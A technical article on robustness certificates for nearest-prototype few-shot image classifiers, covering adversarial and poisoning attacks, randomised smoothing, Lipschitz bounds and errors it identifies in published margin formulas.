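# Certified robustness for few-shot classifiers based on class prototypes

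## Few-shot classification, prototypes and robustness certificates

Few-shot classification is the task of sorting inputs, usually images, into classes with only a handful of labelled examples each. One of the simplest methods, still common, uses a neural network to turn each image into a vector, averages the vectors of each class to get a prototype, and gives a new image the label of the nearest prototype.

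Few-shot classifiers based on prototypes, like other neural network classifiers, are vulnerable to adversarial attack. An attacker can usually change the label a classifier assigns to an image by altering the image too slightly for a person to notice. A robustness certificate is a proof that no alteration within a stated limit can change the label of a given image. Certificates for large classifiers with a fixed list of classes have existed since 2019. Extending them to prototypes is less direct, and some published proofs are loose or wrong.

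### The task and the prototypical network

An N-way K-shot task has N classes and K labelled examples of each. Those N·K examples form the support set, and a new input to classify is called a query. In a 5-way 5-shot image task, the classifier has 25 labelled images and must assign each query to one of five classes, so random guessing has an expected accuracy of 20%.

Retraining a whole network on 25 images would overfit badly. Snell, Swersky and Zemel (2017), in *Prototypical Networks for Few-shot Learning*, got around this by leaving the network alone once a new task arrives. Their encoder f maps an input to a vector, its embedding. The prototype of class k is the mean embedding of its support examples x₁, …, x_K:

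c_k = (1/K) · [f(x₁) + … + f(x_K)]

A query x then gets the label of the class with the smallest distance ‖f(x) − c_k‖. Adding a class requires running the encoder K times and averaging the outputs.

Only f is therefore learned, and it is trained beforehand on many small practice tasks called episodes. For each episode, the training program draws some classes at random, splits their images into support examples and queries, and computes the prototypes. It gives each class k a probability proportional to exp(−d_k), where d_k is the squared distance from the query to that class's prototype, and adjusts f to make the correct class more probable. The test classes never appear in training. On miniImageNet, a benchmark of 84×84 colour images in 100 classes, Snell and colleagues trained on 64 classes, used 16 to monitor progress and tested on the remaining 20. They reached 68.20% accuracy on 5-way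 5-shot tasks and 49.42% with a single example per class. Training on tasks harder than the test helped, and the 5-shot result came from training with 20 classes per episode.

Expanding the squared distance ‖f(x) − c_k‖² gives a term ‖f(x)‖² that is the same for every class and so doesn't affect the comparison. The classifier therefore picks the class with the highest score 2c_k·f(x) − ‖c_k‖². This score is linear in the embedding f(x), so any nonlinearity in the classifier comes from f. In embedding space, the boundary between two classes is the hyperplane halfway between their prototypes, perpendicular to the line joining them.

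### Pretrained encoders

Today the encoder is usually a large pretrained model that stays frozen. Two common choices are CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with their captions, and DINOv2, which Meta trained on unlabelled images. *Improving Robustness of Foundation Models in Domain Adaptation with Soup-Adapters* (2025) describes prototypes and nearest neighbours as the usual ways to turn such models into classifiers. The formula has hardly changed since 2017. *Foundation Models as Class-Incremental Learners for Dermatological Image Classification* (2025) applies it unchanged to skin lesions, and *ShellfishNet* (2026), a benchmark of marine molluscs, changes it only by scaling the embeddings and the finished prototypes to length one. On that benchmark, DINOv2 outperformed four other encoders with 1, 5, 10 and 20 images per class, and reached 83.35% with 20.

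But the mollusc encoders had already gone through 100 epochs of supervised training on that dataset, so the classes were not new. CLIP has a less visible version of the same problem. In *Rethinking Few Shot CLIP Benchmarks*, Kravets, Chen and Namboodiri (2025) argue that CLIP was almost certainly exposed to the standard few-shot datasets during pretraining. They used an unlearning procedure to remove its knowledge of the test classes, then reran thirteen methods of adapting CLIP from a few examples. Accuracy fell by 55% on average, and that of CoOp, a well-known method, fell from 71.4% to about 15.3%. The thirteen methods did not include plain prototypes, for which the drop may be a different size. CLIP's prior exposure is the same with prototypes, though, so when a paper on certificates reports accuracy above 90% with CLIP, that figure may partly reflect it.

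Work on certifying the embeddings themselves adds the condition that every output of f has length one. *Smoothed Embeddings for Certified Few-Shot Learning* (Pautov, Kuznetsova and colleagues, 2022) uses this condition in its proof. The prototypes can be shorter, since the average of several unit vectors has length less than one unless the vectors are all identical.

### How a small change flips a label

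In an example 2-way 2-shot task with two-dimensional embeddings, the two cat examples embed at (1, 0) and (0.8, 0.6), and the two dog examples at (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8). The prototypes are then (0.9, 0.3) for cat and (0.3, 0.9) for dog, and the boundary between them is the diagonal where the two coordinates are equal. A query photograph of a cat embeds at (0.76, 0.65). It lies 0.38 from the cat prototype and 0.52 from the dog prototype, so the classifier labels it correctly, but it is only 0.08 from the boundary. If an attacker alters the photograph so that its embedding moves to (0.65, 0.76), the classifier labels it "dog".

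The size of the alteration needed depends on how much f stretches distances around this photograph. If f stretches them by a factor of 20 in the right direction, a change to the image of Euclidean norm 0.004 is enough to reach the diagonal. Ordinary training does nothing to keep the stretch small, and an attacker can search for the worst direction.

Small changes to an image can easily defeat an ordinary prototypical network. In *Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Learning*, Goldblum, Fowl and Goldstein (2019) attacked one with 20 steps of projected gradient descent, which repeatedly changes the image in the direction that most increases the classifier's error. No colour value could change by more than 8/255 of the full range. Accuracy fell from 70.23% to 0.00% on 5-shot miniImageNet and from 79.66% to 0.00% on the CIFAR-FS benchmark. Accuracy also fell to 0.00% for a rival method that uses a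 support vector machine to set boundaries with a wide margin from the support examples. Placing the boundary more carefully evidently does not help if such small changes to the image can move its embedding under f across the boundary.

Scale and better pretraining have not fixed this vulnerability. In *Dithering Defense*, Belousov, Pulfer and colleagues (2026) attacked a classifier built on a frozen DINOv2, and changes of at most 3/255 per pixel value cut its accuracy from 94.89% to 0.00%. In another experiment, the attack ignored classes and only turned an image's embedding away from its original direction, which cut the precision of image retrieval from 84.46% to 0.46%. A nearest-prototype classifier works from the same kind of embedding, so it would probably not fare much better. *Towards Fine-Grained Robustness* (2026) reports that undefended CLIP averages 0.3% accuracy under attack on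 ImageNet and its variants.

### Attacks on the query and attacks on the support set

In all of these experiments the attacker changed the input to be classified, but an attacker can also change a few-shot classifier's support examples. *Adversarial Attacks are a Surprisingly Strong Baseline for Poisoning Few-Shot Meta-Learners* (Oldewage, Bronskill and Turner, 2022) distinguishes a query attack, which alters one query after the classifier has adapted to its task, from poisoning, which alters support examples and so can affect every later query.

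The two-dimensional task shows the difference. Suppose the attacker leaves the cat photograph unchanged and replaces the support image at (1, 0) with one that embeds at (−1, 0). The cat prototype moves to (−0.1, 0.3), which is 0.93 from the query, and the classifier now labels the photograph "dog". The prototype moves this far because it is the average of only two support images (K = 2).

Oldewage and colleagues optimised their poisoned images jointly, using gradients through the whole process of adapting to the support set. An attacker with full access to the model could greatly reduce accuracy on queries not used in the attack by altering 20% of the support images. Against a different encoder, the attack lost its advantage over cruder poisoning. Oldewage and colleagues kept each altered image close to its original, whereas Wang, Zou and Jia (2024), in *FCert*, let the attacker replace up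 to T support examples with arbitrary ones, including their labels. This attack is limited by the number of examples replaced rather than by their distance from the originals, and the proofs of robustness against it are quite different from those for query attacks.

### A failed attack is not a proof

Goldblum and colleagues also proposed a defence: attacking the queries during training so that f learns to withstand such attacks. Their defended prototypical network kept 27.99% accuracy under attack on 5-shot miniImageNet, but its accuracy without attack fell from 70.23% to 52.04%. The 27.99% is only an upper bound on the network's robustness, because a failed attack on an image may mean either that no label-changing alteration exists within the limit or that the search missed it.

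The track record suggests that searches for adversarial examples miss a lot. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018) found that seven of nine defences from one leading conference appeared strong because their gradients misled the attack, a problem that better attacks could get around. The usual advice afterwards was to test every defence with an adaptive attack, one designed for that defence. In *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses*, Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) then broke thirteen more defences whose designers had tried to follow this advice. *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* (2026) still describes the field as a cycle of defences proposed and broken.

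A certificate gets out of the cycle because it covers every alteration within the limit, including those that nobody has thought of searching for.

### Certified radius and certified accuracy

A certified radius for a classifier H at a query x is a number r together with a proof that H(x + δ) = H(x) for every change δ of Euclidean norm below r. The radius depends on both the query and the method of proof. A loose proof gives a smaller r than the classifier's actual robustness allows, so the nearest input that changes the label may lie well beyond r.

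Clean accuracy is the share of queries that the classifier labels correctly when nobody attacks. Certified accuracy at radius r is the share that it labels correctly with a certified radius of at least r. If 70 of 100 queries get the right label and 40 of those have a radius of 0.5 or more, clean accuracy is 70% and certified accuracy at 0.5 is 40%. Certified accuracy never rises as r grows, and it never exceeds the clean accuracy of the same classifier. Comparisons between papers often get this wrong, because the certified classifier is usually a modified version of the original with lower clean accuracy. For poisoning, T replaces r. Lai, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Provably Robust Adaptation for Language-Empowered Foundation Models*, count a query as certified if it keeps its correct label under any poisoning of up to T support examples.

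The definition needs the word "correctly" because, without it, a useless classifier that gave every input the same label would have an unlimited certified radius everywhere. *Position* (Cullen, Montague and colleagues, 2025) applies this point to deployed systems, where nobody knows the true label. There, a certificate establishes that the label is stable around the image as received, but the label may still be wrong, or an attacker may have altered the image before it arrived.

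### The smoothing theorem for ordinary classifiers

The main source of certificates for large networks is randomised smoothing, and the standard result is due to Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*. Take any classifier h that maps an image to a label. Its smoothed version H adds Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every colour value of x, and returns the label that h is most likely to give to the noisy copy. Suppose that label A wins with probability p, and that p is above one half. Then

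H(x + δ) = A for every δ with ‖δ‖ < σ · Φ⁻¹(p).

Here Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. Φ⁻¹(p) is 0 at p = 0.5, about 1.28 at p = 0.9 and about 2.33 at p = 0.99. So if h gives label A to 90% of noisy copies at σ = 0.5, the certified radius is about 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64. If h gives label A to 99% of them, the radius is about 1.16.

The proof considers the worst possible h for a fixed change δ. Among all classifiers that give label A to a share p of the noise around x, the one that gives it to the smallest share of the noise around x + δ has a flat boundary perpendicular to δ, at distance σ·Φ⁻¹(p) from x. This follows from an argument like the Neyman–Pearson lemma. That classifier gives A to a share Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − ‖δ‖/σ) of the noise around x + δ, which stays above one half exactly as long as ‖δ‖ is below σ·Φ⁻¹(p). Every other h with the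 same p gives A to at least as large a share. Since h could have this flat boundary, no larger radius can be certified from p alone.

With many classes, a label can win without a majority. If the winning label has probability at least p and every other label has probability at most q, the certified radius is (σ/2)·(Φ⁻¹(p) − Φ⁻¹(q)). At σ = 0.5, p = 0.45 and q = 0.20 give a radius of about 0.18.

The theorem holds for any h, so it works even for networks too large for other methods of proof. The difficulty is getting p high enough. For a given p, more noise increases the radius, but it also degrades the image, so h errs more often and p falls. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified 49% of test images at radius 0.5 with σ = 0.25, where the smoothed classifier's clean accuracy was 67%. At radius 3.0, the best choice was σ = 1.00, which gave 12% certified accuracy and 44% clean accuracy.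 In practice, the procedure estimates p by counting the labels h assigns to many noisy copies of the image, with an allowance for sampling error. If the most common label is still uncertain, the procedure abstains.

A nearest-prototype classifier also returns a label, so it can replace h. Pautov and colleagues instead averaged the noisy embeddings, which requires a separate theorem.

### What a radius means in pixels

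An 84×84 colour image has 84 × 84 × 3 = 21,168 colour values. If each value runs from 0 to 1, a change of norm r spread evenly over the image alters every value by r/√21,168, or about r/145.5. For r = 0.64 that is 0.0044, or about 1.1 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255. A less even change of the same norm has a smaller average size, but it can alter single values much more. A change confined to one value would shift it by 163 steps.

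The attack that reduced the prototypical network's accuracy to 0.00% could change every value by 8 steps, which amounts to a norm of up to 4.56 on such an image. That is about seven times the certified radius of 0.64 in the worked case, so the certificate would not rule out the attack. This gap is typical, as *Laundering AI Authority with Adversarial Examples* reports that the radii certified by smoothing are smaller than changes people cannot see.

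## Why a nearest-prototype classifier is hard to certify

Certifying a nearest-prototype classifier requires knowing how far the query's embedding can move before another prototype becomes the nearest, and how far a change to the image can move the embedding. Elementary geometry gives the first distance exactly, for any encoder and any number of classes, although Pautov and colleagues printed the formula incorrectly. The second is much harder to determine because it depends on how a deep network behaves on every image near the query.

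### The distance to the boundary

Let g be the query's embedding. It can be the plain output f(x) or the average over noisy copies that Pautov and colleagues use, since the geometry is the same for both. Number the prototypes by their distance from g, so that c_1 is the nearest and c_k is any rival. At a point z in embedding space, the difference

D(z) = ‖z − c_k‖² − ‖z − c_1‖²

is positive where c_1 is nearer than c_k, and zero on the boundary between them. Like the class scores, D is linear, so moving from g to g + Δ lowers it by exactly 2Δ·(c_k − c_1). For a movement of a given length, the drop is largest when Δ points in the direction from c_1 to c_k, where it equals 2‖Δ‖·‖c_k − c_1‖. The embedding can therefore reach the boundary with a movement of length

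m_k = (‖g − c_k‖² − ‖g − c_1‖²) / (2‖c_k − c_1‖)

and with nothing shorter. Voráček and Hein (2022), in *Provably Adversarially Robust Nearest Prototype Classifiers*, give the same expression for prototypes compared by Euclidean distance.

For the cat photograph from the two-dimensional example, the squared distances to the cat and dog prototypes are 0.1421 and 0.2741, and the prototypes are 0.849 apart. So m_2 = 0.1320 / 1.697 = 0.078, which rounds to the 0.08 quoted earlier.

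With more than two classes, there is one boundary per rival class, and the label does not change as long as the embedding crosses none of them. The embedding margin m is therefore the smallest of m_2, …, m_N. This margin is exact, because a ball of radius m around g touches the nearest boundary but crosses none. Even with a thousand classes, finding the minimum takes very little computation compared with a single pass through the encoder.

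### An extra square in the published formula

Theorem 2 of Pautov and colleagues is meant to give this distance, but the denominator in print is 2‖c_2 − c_1‖², with the norm squared. Their own proof implies the unsquared norm. Its last steps establish that

2(c_2 − c_1)·Δ = ‖g − c_2‖² − ‖g − c_1‖²

and that Δ = γ(c_2 − c_1)/‖c_2 − c_1‖, where γ is the distance they want. Substituting the second into the first turns the left side into 2γ‖c_2 − c_1‖, which has only one factor of the norm. A check on scale exposes the slip without any algebra. If every embedding and prototype became twice as long, the distance to the boundary would double, but the printed expression would stay the same.

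The printed formula gives the true margin divided by the distance between the two prototypes. If the prototypes are 0.5 apart, the result is twice the true margin, and any radius computed from it is also doubled. When they are more than 1 apart, the result is too small, so the certificate is valid but smaller than it could be. In a one-shot task with unit-length embeddings, two prototypes are less than 1 apart whenever the angle between them is below 60 degrees. The formula is therefore unsafe for classes that the encoder places close together, which are also the classes an attacker can most easily swap. One of the paper's three datasets contains 200 bird species, many so alike that Pautov and colleagues call the task challenging even for humans.

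The paper's Algorithm 2, which computes the margin in practice, contains the same squared denominator. If the code follows the printed algorithm, the certified radii are too large for close pairs of prototypes and too small for distant ones, so the reported certified accuracy is wrong. If the code uses the unsquared norm, the error is only in the text.

The squared denominator also appears in a later paper that Pautov co-authored, *Certification of Speaker Recognition Models to Additive Perturbations* (Korzh, Karimov and colleagues, 2024). The paper treats each speaker as a class and averages the embeddings of a few recordings to get the prototype. It quotes the earlier method's radius as a baseline, with the squared denominator in both the preprint and the 2025 conference version. Its own certificate divides by the unsquared norm.

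The printed formula could distort the comparison between the two methods. Korzh and colleagues use prototypes of length one, so two speakers whose prototypes are at right angles are 1.41 apart, and the formula would understate the older method's radius by that factor. In the conference version, they describe their improvement over the older method as marginal. If they computed the baseline with the formula as printed, the error could account for much of that improvement.

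### Why the second-nearest prototype is not enough

Pautov and colleagues also check only one rival, the second-nearest prototype. That sounds harmless, but the second-nearest prototype need not have the nearest boundary.

Suppose that g and three prototypes lie on a line, with g = 0, c_1 = 0.5, c_2 = 0.6 and c_3 = −0.65. The nearest prototype is c_1 and the second-nearest is c_2. The boundary between c_1 and c_2 is at 0.55, so m_2 = 0.55. The boundary between c_1 and c_3 is at −0.075, so m_3 = 0.075. A certificate based on c_2 alone would therefore overstate the margin more than sevenfold. Using the squared denominator as well would give a margin of 5.5, even though no two embeddings in this space can be more than 2 apart.

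To see where the intuition fails, write d_k for the distance from g to c_k and factor the formula:

m_k = ½(d_k − d_1) · (d_k + d_1)/‖c_k − c_1‖

The first factor is smallest for the second-nearest prototype. The second factor depends on direction. It equals 1 when g lies on the line between c_1 and c_k, and it is large when c_1 and c_k sit close together on the same side of g. In the example, the factors are 0.05 and 11 for c_2, and 0.075 and 1 for c_3. In a classifier with two gull species and a sparrow, a query image of a gull might embed slightly towards the sparrows. The other gull species may then have the second-nearest prototype, although the sparrow boundary is closer.

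By the triangle inequality, the second factor is at least 1, so half the difference between the two smallest distances, ½(d_2 − d_1), is always a valid margin, and it depends only on the two nearest prototypes. In the example it is 0.05, a little below the true margin of 0.075. The factorisation also shows that checking only c_2 can overstate the margin by a factor of at most (d_1 + d_2)/‖c_2 − c_1‖, though this bound is weak when c_1 and c_2 nearly coincide.

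Even when the prototypes are scaled to length one, the second-nearest prototype may not have the nearest decision boundary. For example, if c_1, c_2 and c_3 lie on the unit circle at 0°, 20° and −32°, a unit-length query embedding at −5° is nearest to c_1. It is 25° from c_2 and 27° from c_3, so c_2 is second-nearest. But the boundary between c_1 and c_3, at −16°, is 0.19 from the query, while the boundary between c_1 and c_2, at 10°, is 0.26 away. Korzh and colleagues state that their method requires only the two closest prototypes, and their algorithm relies on this. Their default experiment has 1,118 speakers, so the algorithm leaves 1,116 rivals unchecked for each query. Computing m_k for all of them would fix the geometric problem with very little extra computation.

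### A margin is not yet a radius

Even a correct margin does not determine how large an attack must be to change the predicted label. In a 5-way 5-shot task, the margin depends only on the encoder's output for 26 images, the 25 support images and the query. Two encoders can agree on all 26, and so have identical margins, but differ on perturbed versions of those images. The predicted label could then withstand every perturbation of norm 1 with one encoder and change under a perturbation of norm 0.001 with the other.

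A Lipschitz constant supplies the missing link. If f never stretches a distance by more than a factor L, a change δ moves the embedding by at most L‖δ‖. The label therefore holds for every change with ‖δ‖ below

r = m / L.

For the cat photograph, L = 20 gives a certified radius of 0.0039. This is only a lower limit on the distortion an attacker needs, since the direction in which f stretches most may not lead to the nearest boundary. Pautov and colleagues describe r as the minimum distortion required to change the prediction, a stronger claim than their proof supports.

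An upper bound on L is easy to compute for most convolutional networks, but for deep ones it is too loose to be useful. The bound multiplies the stretch factors of the layers, so ten layers that can each double a distance give a bound of 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and the radius for the cat photograph shrinks to 0.00008. The true constant is usually much smaller, because the direction that one layer stretches most is seldom the one that the next layer stretches most. Proving this for a particular network requires analysing the layers jointly, which is harder than multiplying their stretch factors.

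Large pretrained encoders have the same weakness. *Feature-Space Smoothing* (Xia, Ding and colleagues, 2026) attributes successful attacks on current models to insufficient local smoothness and uncontrolled Lipschitz continuity. For encoders such as CLIP, it proposes averaging the output over Gaussian noise added to the input, which limits how much the output can change relative to a change in the input, whatever the underlying network.

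### Prototypes placed directly in input space

Nearly all of this difficulty comes from the encoder. Some nearest-prototype classifiers have no encoder and compare the query directly with prototypes that are images, or at least points in image space. For these classifiers, f is the identity, L = 1, and the margin is the certified radius.

*Fast Adversarial Robustness Certification of Nearest Prototype Classifiers for Arbitrary Seminorms* (Saralajew, Holdijk and Villmann, 2020) certifies such classifiers with the half-difference ½(d_2 − d_1), where d_2 is now the distance to the nearest prototype of another class. The paper first proves that the half-difference is how far every prototype could move without changing the query's label, then that no smaller change to the query can alter the label either. Once the classifier has computed its distances, the certificate takes one more arithmetic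 operation. The proof works for any distance that satisfies the triangle inequality and scales in proportion to the difference between two points, provided that the classifier and the attack limit use the same one.

Voráček and Hein improved on the half-difference bound by computing the exact distance to the decision boundary. Suppose a query image is 20 from its own prototype and 21 from a rival, and the prototypes are 12 apart. Half the difference between the first two distances gives a certified radius of 0.5. The exact formula gives (441 − 400)/24 = 1.71, more than three times as much. They report a further significant improvement from requiring the attacker's image to be valid, with every colour value between 0 and 1. Parts of the boundary lie outside that range, so the nearest valid point on it can be farther away than the formula indicates.

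When a nearest-prototype classifier has several prototypes per class, the exact radius no longer has a closed form, because the label stays the same as long as any prototype of the right class is nearest. If the classifier uses Euclidean distance, the radius can still be computed efficiently, by quadratic programming for attacks of limited Euclidean norm and by linear programming for attacks that limit the change to each colour value separately. If it instead sums the absolute differences between colour values, computing the exact radius against a Euclidean attack is NP-hard, meaning that no known method avoids exponential time in the worst case.

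On MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, Voráček and Hein obtained better guarantees against Euclidean attacks than neural networks had, and beat randomised smoothing at large radii. MNIST suits the method because two images of the same digit overlap in many pixels. On CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour photographs in ten classes, they report that prototypes compared by pixel distance are not competitive. Few-shot learning would make this worse, because the pixel average of five photographs of different dogs is a blur, and the image nearest to it may well be one with a similar background.

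For CIFAR-10 they therefore replaced pixel distance with LPIPS, a distance computed from the internal activations of AlexNet, an older image network, with weights fitted to human judgements of similarity. Their certified accuracy exceeded the uncertified accuracy that an earlier, adversarially trained network had achieved under attack. These certificates also use LPIPS to limit the attack, so the proof does not need a bound on how much AlexNet stretches pixel distances. As a result, they do not cover a change that is tiny in pixels but large in LPIPS. They are useful to the extent that LPIPS tracks what people see, and there is decent evidence that it does so better than pixel distance. Applied to a few-shot encoder, the same approach would certify that no image with a nearby embedding gets another label, which already follows from the margin and offers no protection against an attacker who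 works on pixels.

### Exact verification and interval bounds

It is also possible to keep the encoder and analyse it directly. The prototypes are no obstacle to this. The predicted class beats rival k exactly when

2(c_1 − c_k)·f(x) + ‖c_k‖² − ‖c_1‖² > 0,

and this linear comparison amounts to one extra layer at the end of the network. Scaling f to length one adds a nonlinear step, but that step drops out when the prototypes also have equal length. The constant term is then zero, and only the sign of (c_1 − c_k)·f(x) matters, which scaling cannot change. Methods developed for verifying ordinary classifiers should therefore carry over, along with their problems of scale.

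An exact method determines whether any image within the attack limit violates the inequality. A network of ReLU units, which pass on positive values and replace negative ones with zero, is linear for any fixed pattern of active and inactive units, so a solver can check one pattern easily. But if 50 units could each be active or inactive within the attack limit, there are up to 2⁵⁰ patterns, about 10¹⁵. Solvers rule out many at a time, but in the worst case the work still grows exponentially with the number of such units, which tends to rise with wider attack limits and deeper networks. Voráček and Hein describe exact computation as restricted to very small networks. CLIP and DINOv2 usually come as transformers, whose attention layers are not piecewise linear, so this approach cannot handle them without approximation.

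Interval bounds are fast to compute but inexact. The method assigns each colour value a range, such as 0.50 ± 0.01, and uses these ranges to compute a range for every unit in the first layer, then the second, and so on to the embedding. It certifies the label if the inequality holds throughout the final ranges. This takes about as much computation as two passes through the network.

The method's weakness is that it tracks a range for each unit but not how the units vary together. Suppose a layer has inputs a and b and outputs (a + b)/√2 and (a − b)/√2. This layer rotates the plane by 45 degrees and reflects it, so it doesn't change any distances. But if a and b can each vary by 0.01, each output can vary by 0.014, and the method assumes the outputs can take any combination of values within their ranges. The next such layer therefore widens the ranges by √2 again. After 20 layers they are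 1,024 times as wide, even though all the layers preserve distances. In a real encoder, the ranges soon cover every prototype's region, so the method can't certify any prediction.

Tighter relaxations track some of the dependence between units but take more computation. One well-known relaxation encloses the reachable outputs in a convex polytope, which Saralajew and colleagues judged infeasible for deep networks. Another option is to train the network with its interval bounds in the objective, so that its weights keep the ranges narrow. This can work well for small attack limits, but it requires training the encoder for the purpose, so it doesn't help with a frozen encoder that someone else has trained on hundreds of millions of images.

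### Encoders that cannot stretch distances

A cleaner solution would be an encoder with L = 1 by construction. If no layer can increase the distance between two inputs, neither can the whole network, however deep it is. Orthogonal weight matrices have this property, and so does the ReLU. The certified radius would then simply be the margin:

r = m.

For the cat photograph, the radius would be 0.078, twenty times the radius at L = 20, if the encoder still produced the same embeddings. Certification would take one pass through the network and no noise samples, so unlucky sampling could not produce a false certificate.

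Requiring embeddings to have length one fits this design poorly. Scaling a vector of length 0.1 up to length one also stretches the distances around it tenfold, so an encoder that normalises its output has L = 1 only if the raw output never gets short. In a one-shot task, unit length also limits the certified radius of an encoder with L = 1 to at most 1, because all prototypes have length one, every boundary passes through the origin, and no embedding can be more than 1 away from a boundary. On an 84×84 colour image, a radius of 1 corresponds to changing every colour value by 1.75 steps out of 255. Snell and colleagues did not normalise their embeddings, and an encoder with L = 1 would probably do better without normalisation too.

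Rescaling an existing encoder does not make it easier to certify. Dividing CLIP's outputs by its Lipschitz constant gives L = 1, but it shrinks every margin by the same factor, so m/L does not change. The Lipschitz constraint has to be applied during training, when it forces the network to separate classes without amplifying small differences between images. This would reduce accuracy on new classes by an amount that is hard to guess from results on fixed classes.

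For classifiers with a fixed list of classes, Voráček and Hein cite several methods with deterministic guarantees, some of which work by controlling Lipschitz constants. The few-shot certificates of Pautov et al. and Korzh et al. instead smooth an encoder that has no such constraint. Xia et al. also do this in their more general certificate for tasks that compare embeddings by cosine similarity. An encoder with a known and small Lipschitz constant needs no smoothing. Korzh et al. write that a guarantee cannot be achieved directly for the unsmoothed encoder, which is a fair practical judgement about the pretrained speech networks in their experiments but is not true of all encoders.

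### Training without the test classes

Methods that build a certificate into training face a further problem in few-shot learning, because the classes are not known during training. Voráček and Hein could train their prototypes to enlarge the certified radius for each digit because they knew the same ten digits would appear in the test. Saralajew and colleagues showed that a common training objective, which pulls each example towards its own class's prototype and pushes it away from the nearest wrong one, directly enlarges the half-difference. In a few-shot task, the classifier computes its prototypes after training by averaging the support images the user supplies.

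In the ratio m/L, a bound on L that holds for all inputs is also valid for new classes, so certificates remain sound. Training on many practice tasks can encourage a wide margin m between the practice classes, but two new classes may still lie close together, and their certified radii will then be small even with a well-behaved encoder. The problem is worse for interval training, which keeps the ranges narrow around training images but may leave them wide around new kinds of images. The bounds would still be correct there, but too loose to certify much.

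Training can at least target the encoder's sensitivity without reference to classes. Xia and colleagues keep a pretrained encoder frozen and add a denoiser before it and a small correcting network after it. They train both without labels to make noisy copies of an image embed close to the clean original. This objective also applies to images from classes that have not yet been defined, but it does not move the prototypes of similar classes apart.

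## Smoothing the embedding

A frozen encoder such as CLIP has no useful known Lipschitz constant, but averaging its output over Gaussian noise produces a function that does. For a query x, the smoothed embedding is

g(x) = E[f(x + ε)].

Here ε is a noise vector whose D entries, one for each colour value, are drawn independently from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation σ, and E is the average over ε. The classifier gives the query the label of the prototype nearest to g(x). Pautov and colleagues smooth only the query and compute the prototypes from the clean support images with the unsmoothed f. The proof still holds because altering the query does not move the prototypes.

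Their Theorem 1 states that if f(x) has length one for every x, then for any two inputs x and x′

‖g(x) − g(x′)‖ ≤ L‖x − x′‖, with L = √(2/(πσ²)) ≈ 0.80/σ.

The constant depends only on σ, not on the encoder's architecture, the image size or the embedding dimension. At σ = 0.5 it is 1.60. Pautov and colleagues derived it for unit-length embeddings and combined it with the margin between prototypes. The general idea is a little older. *Center Smoothing* (Kumar and Goldstein, 2021) credits an earlier paper with showing that averaging a bounded vector-valued function over noise produces a function with a bounded Lipschitz constant.

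### The proof

The first step moves x out of f. Writing y = x + ε turns the average into an integral,

g(x) = ∫ f(y) · p(y − x) dy,

where p is the density of the noise. Now x appears only in p, which is smooth, so g has a derivative even where f jumps. (The theorem lists differentiability of g as an assumption, but any bounded f guarantees it.) When x moves in a unit direction v, the density changes at the rate p(y − x) · (y − x)·v/σ². The smoothed embedding therefore changes at the rate

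(1/σ²) · E[f(x + ε) · (ε·v)].

The second step uses the fact that the length of an average is at most the average of the lengths. Since f(x + ε) always has length one, the rate is at most (1/σ²) · E|ε·v|.

The remaining quantity is the mean absolute value of ε·v, the component of the noise along v. Gaussian noise has the same distribution in every direction, so this component is a zero-mean normal variable with standard deviation σ, whichever v the attacker picks. Pautov and colleagues show this by rotating the coordinates until v is the first axis, which leaves only the first entry of the noise vector. Its mean absolute value is σ√(2/π), and dividing by σ² gives L = √(2/π)/σ. Along the straight line from x to x′, g changes by at most L per unit of distance, which proves the theorem.

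In the rotation step, the printed proof mistakenly leaves the rotation matrix inside the integral, where it would have to multiply an embedding of a different dimension. The correct factor is the absolute value of the matrix's determinant, which is 1, so the result still holds.

L is the smallest constant that holds for every encoder f whose outputs have length one. For example, if f outputs a unit vector u on one side of a flat boundary through x and −u on the other, the smoothed encoder g changes at exactly the rate L as the input crosses the boundary at x. The two outputs cancel there, so g(x) = 0. An encoder can reach this worst-case rate only where its noisy embeddings cancel in this way, so a bound that takes the cancellation into account can be tighter.

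### What a careless bound costs

The proof works because it treats ε·v as a single component of the noise. A more obvious bound, also valid, is that |ε·v| is at most ‖ε‖, the length of the whole noise vector. But that length averages about σ√D, so the Lipschitz constant would be about √D/σ. For an 84×84 colour image, D is 21,168 and √D is 145.5, which makes the constant 182 times larger and every certified radius 182 times smaller. For a 224×224 image, a common input size for CLIP, the factor is 486. Pautov and colleagues note that the straightforward generalisation of the proof for ordinary classifiers leads to the expected norm of a Gaussian vector, which grows with the dimension.

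Another shortcut, bounding each coordinate of the embedding separately, gives too large a constant. Every coordinate of f lies between −1 and 1, so each coordinate of g changes by at most L per unit of distance. Combining these bounds over 512 coordinates, the embedding size Pautov and colleagues used, gives √512 · L, or about 23 times the right constant. The bound is loose because f has length 1, so its coordinates can't all be large at once.

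### Why the embeddings need a fixed length

The proof uses unit length only in its second step, which requires only that no embedding be longer than one. If the embeddings have length at most B, the same argument gives a bound of B√(2/π)/σ. With no limit on length, smoothing may have no effect. Averaging a linear function over symmetric noise returns the same function, so a linear encoder that stretches distances by a factor of 1,000 still does so after smoothing.

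Doubling every embedding doubles both the margins and L, so the overall scale doesn't affect the radius, but uneven lengths can make it much smaller. Suppose most embeddings have length about 10, but some noisy image could produce one of length 1,000. The proof then has to use 1,000 as its bound, and the typical query gets a radius a hundred times smaller than the lengths of the embeddings around it would justify.

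The original prototypical network of Snell and colleagues imposed no such limit, so the theorem doesn't apply to it as published. Pautov and colleagues used a version with an extra fully connected layer and embeddings of length one. This also changes training, because squared distances between unit vectors never exceed 4. With probabilities proportional to exp(−d_k), the correct class in a 20-way episode can get at most 1/(1 + 19e⁻⁴), or about 74%. Multiplying the distances by a constant greater than 1 before the exponential would raise this limit. CLIP needs no such change, since its training already compared embeddings by cosine similarity.

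The smoothed embedding g usually has length less than 1 because it averages unit vectors that point in different directions. The closer its length is to 1, the less the embeddings of the noisy copies vary, since their mean squared distance from g is 1 − ‖g‖². If ‖g‖ = 0.9, their root-mean-square distance from g is about 0.44.

### From the margin to a radius

Dividing the embedding margin m of g, taken over all rival prototypes, by the Lipschitz constant gives the certified radius:

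r = m/L = σ√(π/2) · m ≈ 1.25σm.

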